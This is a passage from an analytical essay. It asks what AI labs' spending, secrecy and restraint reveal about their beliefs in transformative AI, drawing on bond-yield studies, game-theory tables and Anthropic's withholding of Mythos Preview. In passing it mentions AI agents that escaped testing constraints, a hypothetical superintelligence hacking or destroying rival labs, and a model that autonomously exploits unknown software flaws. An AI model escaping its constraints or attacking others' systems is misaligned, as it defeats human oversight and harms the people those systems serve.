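A company risks less by borrowing when it can repay from other income. If Alphabet's data centers disappointed, its advertising profits would still cover a good deal of debt. Oracle is more exposed, and in February 2026 it announced a $50 billion financing program for the next year's construction. But its creditors' willingness to lend is weak evidence that they believe in transformative AI. A lender is owed the same amount however powerful AI becomes, so it only has to believe that the borrower will survive.

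Sometimes a customer or supplier provides the money for a company's AI spending. Oracle's reported spending leaves out chips that customers supplied or paid for in advance, so its data centers contain more equipment than Oracle has risked its own money on. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) mentions circular financing deals among the leading companies. In a typical deal, a chipmaker invests in a lab, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the chipmaker invests $10 billion and gets it all back in orders for chips that cost $3 billion to make, it has risked only $3 billion for its stake in the lab, assuming nobody else would have bought the chips. During a shortage, the chipmaker could have sold them to another customer for $10 billion in cash, so it is giving up the full $10 billion.

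Announced totals can be much larger than the sums companies have committed. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In December Nvidia's finance chief said the companies had not yet signed a definitive agreement.

A right to cancel can greatly lower the probability needed to justify a program. Suppose a company announces a $500 billion program that will bring in $2 trillion if AI takes off. If it had to commit the whole amount now, it would need to believe that the probability of AI taking off was at least 25%. If it can spend $50 billion, see how AI develops, and cancel the rest if the news is bad, a probability of 3.2% is enough. It would then be risking $50 billion for a chance at $1.55 trillion, which is the $2 trillion minus the remaining $450 billion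 of spending.

Signed leases, which capital expenditure figures often omit, are harder to escape than letters of intent. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. According to CRE Daily's *Rising Treasury Yields Track Fed Policy, Not AI Spending*, Moody's put such obligations at $662 billion for the major cloud companies in February 2026, mostly off their balance sheets. To judge how much these companies have staked, an observer would need to know the terms for exiting the leases, which the companies seldom publish.

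The executives who decide how much to spend are also mostly risking other people's money. An executive who overspends along with every competitor may keep his job when the market falls, but one who was alone in missing the boom would probably lose his. A founder like Zuckerberg, who has much of his own wealth in the company, has more to lose.

### A believer who holds back

If heavy spending is only weak evidence that a company believes its forecasts about AI, restraint may also be only weak evidence that it doubts them. *The Day After Mythos*, a newsletter essay from 2026, reports that Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he had been conservative about computing power because he did not want to bet the company. The essay points out that this seems inconsistent with Anthropic's description of a future in which the pace of AI progress depends entirely on the supply of computing power.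 Amodei has also predicted that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". An observer might conclude from his caution that he doesn't believe his own forecasts.

The risk of being early is another explanation. In an invented example, a lab has revenue of $12 billion and expects it to triple every year, to $36 billion and then $108 billion. Data centers take about two years to build, so the lab signs contracts now that will cost $90 billion a year once that time has passed. If growth arrives on schedule, revenue covers the contracts with $18 billion to spare. If growth arrives one year late, revenue is $36 billion when the first bills come in, and the lab is short by $54 billion. With $30 billion in reserve, it runs out of money in less than seven months, before the predicted customers arrive the following year, and they buy from other companies.

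Investors could rescue the lab, but it would be asking them for money just after missing its forecast by two thirds. Suppose the large order would add $100 billion to the lab's value if growth came on time, but would destroy the lab, worth $300 billion, if growth came late. The order is worthwhile only if the lab is more than 75% sure that growth will come on time. A chief executive certain that transformative AI was coming, but only 70% sure of the year, would place a smaller order.

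A richer company could survive being a year late, so Alphabet might spend more than Anthropic while expecting less from AI. Ranking the two companies' beliefs by their budgets would then put them in the wrong order.

Caution still counts slightly against the superweapon view, because on that view a lab that comes second may have little left to protect and so has more reason to gamble on coming first. If a lab in Anthropic's position would buy cautiously with probability 0.5 on the superweapon view and 0.8 on the general-purpose view, the likelihood ratio is about 0.6, and an initial estimate of 30% for the superweapon view falls to 21%.

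### What interest rates should do

A lab's budget reflects the views of a few people with unusual information and incentives, while the bond market pools the beliefs of many investors, most of whom have no AI product to sell. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher if these investors expected transformative AI soon.

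People save to spend later. If they expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra dollar will matter less to them then, so they save less now and borrow more. If they expect to be dead, they have even less reason to save. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth may raise the value of shares while extinction would destroy it.

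In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + g/σ

where ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. A risk of extinction acts like extra impatience. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises growth above 30% a year, which would give a rate of 31%.

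Actual rates are nowhere near that. Halperin said in March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. Before the 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues concluded in an online post that, given low long-term rates, either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

Investors may still see a fair chance of transformative AI. Suppose growth will either stay at 1% or jump to 30% in ten years. On the same assumptions, a 10% probability of the jump would raise the 30-year rate only from 2.0% to 2.4%. A 50% probability would raise it to 4.4%, and a 90% probability to nearly 10%. The effect is small at first because investors would hardly care what their bonds paid if they became very rich, so they price the bonds mostly for the world in which growth stays slow. Halperin's conclusion allows for this, since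 he says only that investors do not expect explosive growth with much confidence. He also thinks an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates.

The theory has exceptions, some of which Chow and colleagues list. If AI makes the future more uncertain as well as richer on average, people may save more as a precaution. Rates might also stay low if people mainly care about how much they have compared with others, or if AI keeps leading to new things that people want. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi, economists who study how bond markets respond to AI, explain that the gains may go to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds grow poorer and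 save more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth of about 7% raises the safe rate by only half a percentage point, because the growth is so risky.

Interest rates also have little bearing on the superweapon view itself. They depend on growth and survival, and a weapon could let one country dominate the others without enriching or killing the average bondholder.

### Bond yields around model releases

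Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so some economists look at how they change when AI news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied the yields on American government bonds, the annual return an investor gets by buying at the current price. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

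To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. If releases had no connection with yields, a result this extreme would arise about 4% of the time within 15 trading days either side of a release. Over 30 trading days the figure was 13%, so the longer window is less convincing. They also split the releases by whether the expected date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13.

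Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. But yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that good news about AI progress raises them. Taken literally, a simple model implies that the average release lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else lowered the annual probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. If that were the whole explanation, investors would have had to put the annual probability at 2.9% or more when ChatGPT came out, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several others.

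Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, proposes nearly the opposite interpretation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would raise the government's tax revenue a lot and its spending only slightly, making its debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. Yields would then fall because investors had become more optimistic. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default, which should have fallen if this were the main reason for lower yields.

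The choice of models also affects the result. Nearly all the releases in the original study were closed, meaning the lab kept the model's weights to itself. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Since the technology is similar, investors may have been responding to who would profit from it, or the dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which undermines the part of the original finding that tied yields most closely to AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi reply that their results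 hold up when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used a narrower window of three days around each event. They studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, which many estimates put about 1 percentage point higher than in 2020. Four estimates of the natural rate fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points across the AI news dates, so the rise, which some economists attribute to hopes for AI, occurred on other days. They took their AI dates from the two earlier studies, so their result checks the size of the effect but adds little independent evidence that AI caused it.

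## "If they believed it, they would act differently": evidence from missing actions

Skeptics of the AI labs often argue from what the labs fail to do. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who believed X would do A.
2. These people do not do A.
3. Therefore they do not believe X.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting a premise. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke reports a crude version of the argument from September 2026, that people who expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing data centers instead of posting on Twitter. Its first premise is false, because most people wouldn't turn to violence even if very frightened.

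Other versions of this argument are harder to dismiss. Labs that warn of catastrophe keep building the technology they warn about. OpenAI sells advertising, which seems a strange use of time for a company that expects superintelligence soon. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, sells them to competing labs, though a company that expected a winner-take-all race might keep them for itself.

The first premise, that a believer would do A, is rarely certain, so it's better to ask how often a believer would do it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that someone is a believer. If 90% of believers and 10% of nonbelievers would do A, and the person doesn't do it, the observer should lower that estimate to about 5%. But if A is so drastic that only 10% of believers and 1% of nonbelievers would do it, its absence lowers the estimate only to 28%, even though doing A would have been strong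 evidence of belief.

### Why a believer might keep building

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) then asked why "we" are racing toward a technology that its own builders think could destroy us. The labs were still racing. When several of their leaders called for a slower pace that September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none had named a model they would delay as a result.

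One reply is that a lab that stopped alone would change little. Suppose a lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it stays in the race and 19% if it leaves, because competitors would take over most of its customers and staff. Leaving would lower the risk by one percentage point, and the lab would lose its income and influence.

The table extends this example to two labs, with invented figures. Each earns $10 billion if both race, and a lab that races alone earns $20 billion. If both stop, the risk falls only to 5%, because other developers remain. The last two columns show the lab's income minus the cost of the risk, first for a lab that considers each percentage point of risk as bad as losing $1 billion, then for one that considers it as bad as losing $2 billion.

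| What the labs do | Risk of catastrophe | This lab's income ($ billion) | Payoff at $1 billion per point | Payoff at $2 billion per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| Only this lab races | 19% | 20 | +1 | −18 |
| Only the other lab races | 19% | 0 | −19 | −38 |
| Both stop | 5% | 0 | −5 | −10 |

At $1 billion per point, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. At $2 billion per point, they are in an assurance game. Each still races if the other does, since −30 is better than −38, but prefers to stop if the other stops. With these figures, a lab stops if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will.

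A lab would leave the race unilaterally only if it put the cost of each percentage point of catastrophe risk above $10 billion, which is equivalent to putting the cost of a catastrophe above $1 trillion. Observers therefore learn very little from seeing a lab stay in the race, because a lab that cares nothing about the risk and a lab that would gladly stop if it trusted its competitor both keep racing.

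Critics can reply that anyone who expects human extinction should value preventing it at far more than $1 trillion. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so a lab that gave those lives full weight would quit even if that lowered the risk by only one point. The excuse that stopping alone changes little works better for selfish people than for altruists. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* explains that most of the harm of extinction falls on other people, so someone who would prefer humanity to survive may still take more risk for private gain than is good for society. An observer who sees a lab keep building could therefore infer selfishness as easily as disbelief.

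An altruist must argue instead that the lab makes the race safer by staying in it. If its research and its influence on competitors lower the risk by three points, leaving would raise the risk from 20% to 22%. Amodei (2026) makes this kind of argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants Anthropic to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs compete on safety, and he worries that not building would leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But any lab can claim to be more careful than average, and they can't all be right. People whose salaries and shares depend on the claim are also poor judges of it.

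The first premise is nearly backward for the superweapon view. Goedecke explains that many AI researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop all other AI research, by hacking the other labs, persuading them or even destroying their data centers. Someone who believes this and thinks they can build a safe system has a strong reason to build it first. So continuing to build is not evidence that someone rejects the superweapon view, and may be slight evidence that they hold it.

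### Advertising and the need for revenue

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within 200 days of its launch and had tens of thousands of advertisers. In October, OpenAI introduced a new visual format and more tools for measuring results (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The company is putting effort into the business.

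How strongly an investment in advertising suggests that a company doesn't expect superintelligence soon depends on when the investment pays off. Suppose an advertising business costs $1 billion to build and earns $0.5 billion in its first year and $1.5 billion in its second. It would pay for itself in 16 months, so even an executive who expected superintelligence in three years would approve it. A project that needed until 2036 to break even would be much harder to reconcile with that expectation.

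A lab may also need revenue now to build the AI it expects. Training the next model costs a great deal, and investors more readily finance a company with customers. OpenAI says advertising helps pay for the free version of ChatGPT. Advertising revenue also gives the company some protection if AI progress runs a year or two behind plan, a delay that could otherwise ruin a lab that has already ordered its data centers.

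Long-range plans for advertising would be stronger evidence of what a company believes. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, asks whether ChatGPT could earn $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030. From $1 billion in August 2026, revenue would have to roughly triple every year. A company that invested heavily to reach that figure would be betting that in 2030 people will still choose their own groceries and software, and that advertisers will pay to influence them. That bet would be hard to reconcile with expecting a superintelligence to have remade the economy by then, but it fits the general-purpose view very well. Stan also reports that the price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, so OpenAI has little assurance of reaching $100 billion.

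In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), Demis Hassabis said Google had "no plans" for advertising in its Gemini assistant and warned that rushing it could undermine users' trust. Google was holding off even though Hassabis, at Davos the same week, put AGI five to ten years away. This counts against treating the sale of ads as a sign of doubt about AGI. Google could wait because it already had an enormous advertising business in search.

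Suppose a lab in OpenAI's position would start selling advertisements with probability 0.7 if it expected superintelligence within a few years and 0.9 if it did not. An observer who saw a 30% chance that the lab expected superintelligence that soon would lower that estimate to 25% after the lab started selling advertisements.

### Selling scarce chips

In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview, Patel asked Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, how the company allocates its chips. Huang agreed that there was a shortage but said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. It forecasts demand with its customers, he said, and then fills orders first come, first served, though it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data center isn't ready. Huang said "We don't pick winners" to explain why Nvidia also invests in competing labs, reportedly up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion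 in Anthropic.

Nvidia does not sell entirely freely, however. Huang said it makes sure that American labs hear about its best technology first and have the first chance to buy it. American export rules also limit what it can sell in China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that by November the company had stopped shipping even the older Hopper chips that the US government had licensed, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter. According to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), Colette Kress, interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, confirmed this to investors.

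The halt is weak evidence that Nvidia's leaders now fear a Chinese superweapon. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, so the Chinese sales were only about 2% of it. Trouble with either government, or a shortage of Chinese buyers, could have led to the same decision.

Even a believer in a winner-take-all race might not have hoarded the chips. Patel mentioned that Google's own chips had trained Claude and Gemini, so Nvidia could not have stopped those labs by refusing to sell to them. Huang said suppliers invest in new capacity because they trust Nvidia to sell what they make, so if Nvidia stockpiled its chips, it might soon have fewer of them. To benefit from hoarding, Nvidia would have had to become a frontier lab itself and give up most of a business that earns a gross margin of about 75%.

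The argument from missing actions would also imply that Nvidia has no interest in money, a conclusion nobody draws. In a shortage, a company that cared only about immediate profit would raise its prices until demand matched supply. Nvidia says it doesn't do this, and Huang's explanation was that customers need to be able to rely on the price they were quoted. Forgoing a price increase can make sense for a company that wants to keep its customers for decades.

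That long horizon is some evidence that Nvidia doesn't hold the superweapon view. Someone who did would care a great deal about which customer got the chips, whereas Nvidia acts as if it will go on selling to all of them. If AI is an ordinary industry and nobody knows which company will lead it, investing in every lab is a sensible way to share in the profits. But a minority stake offers little protection against a company that can dominate everyone else.

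What Huang says is consistent with what he does. He told Patel that comparing AI to nuclear weapons was "lunacy" and that Patel's argument for restricting AI chips would apply equally to electricity. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, saw no hint in the first half of the interview that Huang thought he was running anything but an unusually large and profitable hardware business. Huang declared in September that OpenAI's newest model had achieved AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), but he seems to doubt that AGI gives anyone decisive power.

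A chipmaker might keep selling to competing labs with probability 0.5 if its leaders held the superweapon view and 0.98 if they held the general-purpose view. On those numbers, observing that it keeps selling lowers the estimate that they hold the superweapon view from 30% to 18%. Huang's statements add less than they seem to, because the same commercial interest explains them. A chip seller who compared his product to uranium would make an export ban more likely.

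### Beliefs that people do not act on

People also fail to act on sincere beliefs. Many smokers know that smoking could kill them. A researcher may work at a lab because her friends are there and the problems are interesting, although she would be alarmed if she thought about where the work was leading. An ambitious founder may accept a risk of disaster for the chance to be the person who built AGI.

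If a chief executive deceives himself into believing that the risk is 2% because he would have to resign if he believed it was 20%, he will act on the 2% figure. An observer who infers from his conduct that he isn't very worried is right about the belief that matters for prediction, even if the executive would have reached a different figure with less at stake.

Inferring beliefs from missing actions is also harder in organizations, because the people who warn may not be the ones who decide. Hubinger, quoted in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026), wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but he leads a research team and does not run the company. That explanation hardly applies to Anthropic's chief executive, who issues warnings himself and has a large say in how fast the company builds.

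### Missing actions that are hard to excuse

Together, these replies can excuse almost anything. Defenders can say that a lab keeps building because the race forces it to, that it chases customers because it needs the money, and that anything else it does reflects its leaders' ordinary human failings. Conduct can't test a belief that is compatible with all possible conduct, so critics are right to ask what a believer would have to do.

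The best evidence comes from steps that a lab could take alone, at little cost and without losing ground to competitors, but doesn't. If a step costs $100 million and lowers the risk by a tenth of a point, a lab that values each point of risk reduction at $2 billion gets $200 million worth of safety from it, whatever its competitors do. A lab that knows about the step and doesn't take it either values a point at less than $1 billion or doubts that the step works. Failing to leave the race showed only that a lab valued a point at less than $10 billion.

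Easy steps are informative mainly when a lab doesn't take them. Suppose a worried lab would take such a step with probability 0.95, and an unconcerned lab that wants good publicity would take it with probability 0.7. If an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab is worried, seeing it take the step raises that estimate to only 37%, but learning that it didn't lowers the estimate to 7%.

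Prompt disclosure of accidents is one such step. Shultz complains that labs were late to admit that their AI agents had escaped testing constraints. A quick report may embarrass a lab, but it needn't reveal how the lab trains its models, and it lets other labs look for the same fault. Basic security is another step, up to the point where it slows research. A lab could also state in advance which test results would make it delay a model, which has almost no downside until a model fails.

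Outside evaluation has become easier to check. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Amodei had committed Anthropic to placing independent evaluators inside the company. How much this matters depends on what the evaluators may publish, and Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over that. Protecting trade secrets justifies cutting some technical details from a report, but not unwelcome conclusions.

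The same article describes Huang's own version of the argument from missing actions. He said companies that worry about safety should simply wait to release their products until they know the products are safe, instead of begging the government to intervene. Companies that wait could lose customers to competitors. Waiting also wouldn't address part of Amodei's concern, since a lab can use an unreleased model to build a more powerful one.

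### Checking a conditional commitment

The obvious move for a lab that is really in an assurance game is to commit to slowing down if the others do. This answers the objection that stopping alone is pointless, but it does little to show that the lab is in an assurance game. In both payoff columns of the table, each lab is better off if the other stops, whatever it does itself. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore make the same offer and hope that its competitor believed it.

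Observers can first check whether the lab drafts terms that others could verify. A pledge to "slow down if everyone does" is too vague for anyone to prove a violation. If the draft states which models it covers, how long each lab must wait and who may inspect the records, cheating is easier to detect, so a lab that intends to cheat has reason to keep the terms vague.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including evaluators inside labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The proposal is far more specific than his call in September. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of the wait internally.

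The two figures fit what a worried lab in a race might do, which is to accept a short delay on its own and a longer one if the law imposes it on every lab. If a lab built a new generation of models every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 50% to 75%. But 14 days is short enough that an unconcerned lab might accept the delay for the publicity. Outsiders also can't see when a model starts to help build the next one, so evaluators inside the company would have to confirm the wait.

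The harder test comes when others begin to comply, because a lab that only pretends to be concerned can then gain by cheating. Suppose two labs in the prisoner's dilemma agree to stop for ten months, and each month brings the payoffs in the table. A lab that keeps the agreement ends up at −50. A lab that cheats gets +1 a month until the other notices and resumes racing, then −10 a month. If the other lab notices after one month, the cheater ends up at −89. Cheating is better than complying only if it stays hidden for at least five months. Good verification therefore makes even an unconcerned lab keep its word, which is excellent for safety but makes compliance weaker evidence of what the lab believes. Compliance is the strongest evidence in the parts of an agreement that are hardest to inspect.

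A leading lab's offer to stop if its rivals do is also weaker evidence that it is worried about catastrophe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares. If every lab waits for the same length of time, the labs stay in the same order. If the leader could still earn $8 billion while both labs were stopped, it would prefer a joint stop as long as it valued a point of risk at more than about $0.9 billion. Without that income, the threshold would be $1.4 billion. The leader can therefore be sincere about the deal but less worried about catastrophe than a follower who accepted the same terms.

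Anthropic's record also gives some reason for doubt, since it withdrew its earlier promise to pause before any test required it to do so. Nobody has yet been able to test the new offer. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. If a close competitor adopted a similar wait and let outsiders confirm it, Anthropic could no longer say it would be slowing down alone. If Anthropic then waited longer, that would be good evidence that it had meant the offer. If it added new conditions instead, observers should conclude that it had probably preferred to race all along.

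## Secrecy and withheld models: danger or product protection

A lab that withholds a finished model gives up sales immediately, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. This would be strong evidence that the lab fears its own technology if companies didn't also guard valuable intellectual property, meaning the inventions and know-how that a company can keep others from using. Intellectual property is the hardest confound to remove because a lab protects a dangerous model and a valuable one in the same ways, by publishing little, securing the weights and choosing its customers carefully.

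Secrecy alone doesn't show whether a company is withholding an AI model because it is dangerous or to protect a product, since the dangerous abilities are mostly the ones customers pay for. A model that is excellent at writing software, for example, is also good at finding flaws in other people's software. The motive is easier to infer when only one explanation fits. The nuclear physicists who Georgy Flyorov noticed had stopped publishing in 1942 had no product to protect, and Coca-Cola's secret recipe could not be used as a weapon.

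Secrecy therefore becomes weaker evidence as models improve. With a mediocre model, a lab that worries about misuse might hide its methods with probability 0.3, and a lab that cares only about business with probability 0.1, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. With a model worth billions of dollars, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.9, and the ratio falls to about 1.06. (These figures and those in the later examples are invented.)

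### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and OpenAI did have a use for publicity, since it was setting up a company that could take investors' money. But product protection is a poor explanation for the delay, because OpenAI had no commercial product to protect and eventually gave the full model away.

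OpenAI was already selling its models when it published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023. The report left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. His admission is credible because safety would have been the more flattering reason. If the balance later shifted as he expected, outsiders could not have seen the change, because OpenAI would have withheld the same details for either reason.

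### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for a model it had decided not to offer to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at hacking. Without human help, the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about. A footnote says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model. The decision is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than it would be if the company had been following a standing procedure.

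Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could fix such flaws before attackers found them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

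Other explanations soon circulated. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reports a theory that Mythos was too large and expensive to offer widely. Anthropic could also have feared that competitors would copy the model through distillation, or wanted the publicity of calling the model too dangerous to sell. The table lists what an observer should expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

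| Main reason | Who gets access | Price | Can smaller models find the same flaws? | When more computing power arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from hacking | Organizations that can fix software | No clear prediction | Mostly not | Restrictions stay until safeguards are ready |
| Too little computing power | Whoever pays most | High | No clear prediction | Anyone can buy the model |
| Fear of distillation | Companies that won't copy the model | No clear prediction | Mostly not, or there would be little to copy | Restrictions stay until the lab can detect copying |
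| Publicity | Famous companies | No clear prediction | Perhaps | No clear prediction |

The list of partners fits the danger explanation well, since they maintain much of the software that hackers would attack. It also fits the publicity explanation, because they include some of the world's best-known companies. It counts somewhat against fear of distillation, because Google competes directly with Anthropic. However, the terms restricted the partners to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic can watch 50 known organizations for signs of copying more easily than millions of anonymous users.

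The price suggests that computing power was scarce. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as its successor, which Anthropic released in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But a company that is only short of computing power can ration it by price, without choosing customers by whether they maintain critical software. Anthropic also gave away $100 million of use, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the Preview's list price.

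Anthropic also tried to give more organizations access to the model before the public release. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the White House rejected a plan to add about 70 companies, partly because officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations would join. If Anthropic had withheld the model only because it couldn't run it for more customers, it would have had little reason to keep adding them.

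A chip shortage matters even if it wasn't the reason for withholding a model. A lab whose chips are already busy serving paying customers loses few sales by holding back another model. If Anthropic could have served only a small fraction of the people who wanted Mythos Preview, withholding it cost much less than outsiders might assume, and the decision is weaker evidence of fear.

### Whether other models could do the same

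*Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback*, from AI Productivity, reports that skeptical developers attributed the restriction to running costs and pointed to what open models could already do. If a smaller model that anyone can download finds the same flaws, withholding Mythos doesn't protect anyone.

A fair comparison would give both models the same code, the same budget and no hints. Recognizing a flaw in ten lines of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. One of Anthropic's examples was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The budget matters too. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but they had a large supply of free computing power, and an older model might have found many of those flaws with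 the same supply.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release reports that in the company's own tests, the new model was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, its next best, at tasks such as writing working attacks, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. If outsiders later matched Mythos with a small model, that would mainly show that Anthropic had overestimated the danger. It would be evidence of insincerity only if Anthropic had known in April what the small model could do.

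Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text, for some of the flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Anyone who later sees the text can check that it produces the same code, so Anthropic could not invent a flaw afterward and claim to have known about it in April. This is good evidence that the model could find real flaws, but much weaker evidence about Anthropic's motive, because a company that wanted publicity would also prefer claims it could prove.

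### The release of Fable 5

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to its release announcement, Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When they flag one about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, only to the Glasswing partners.

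The release alone does not distinguish between the explanations, because Anthropic might have finished its safeguards, obtained more computing power or found a cheaper way to run the model during those nine weeks. Computing power was evidently still short in June, since Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity. It released the model anyway, so a shortage of this kind did not have to prevent a release.

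Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is more informative. They have the same weights, so they should cost about the same to run, and Anthropic charged the same price for both. A shortage of computing power therefore can't explain why anyone could buy one but only vetted organizations could buy the other. Fear of distillation can't easily explain it either, since a company worried about copying would have no special reason to block questions about hacking. The arrangement has lasted, apart from a June government order that interrupted access to both models. In October Anthropic created three levels of access for security professionals, and it still limits the less restricted version to vetted users, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

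An observer might start with a 30% estimate that danger from hacking was the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview. If that was the reason, Anthropic would keep the unprotected version restricted with probability 0.9. If the main reason was a shortage of computing power, it might do so with probability 0.1. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, so seeing Anthropic keep that version restricted would raise the estimate to 79%. However, a company that didn't think hacking was a serious threat might still fear being sued or blamed for an attack. If this raised the second probability to 0.4, the estimate would rise only to 49%.

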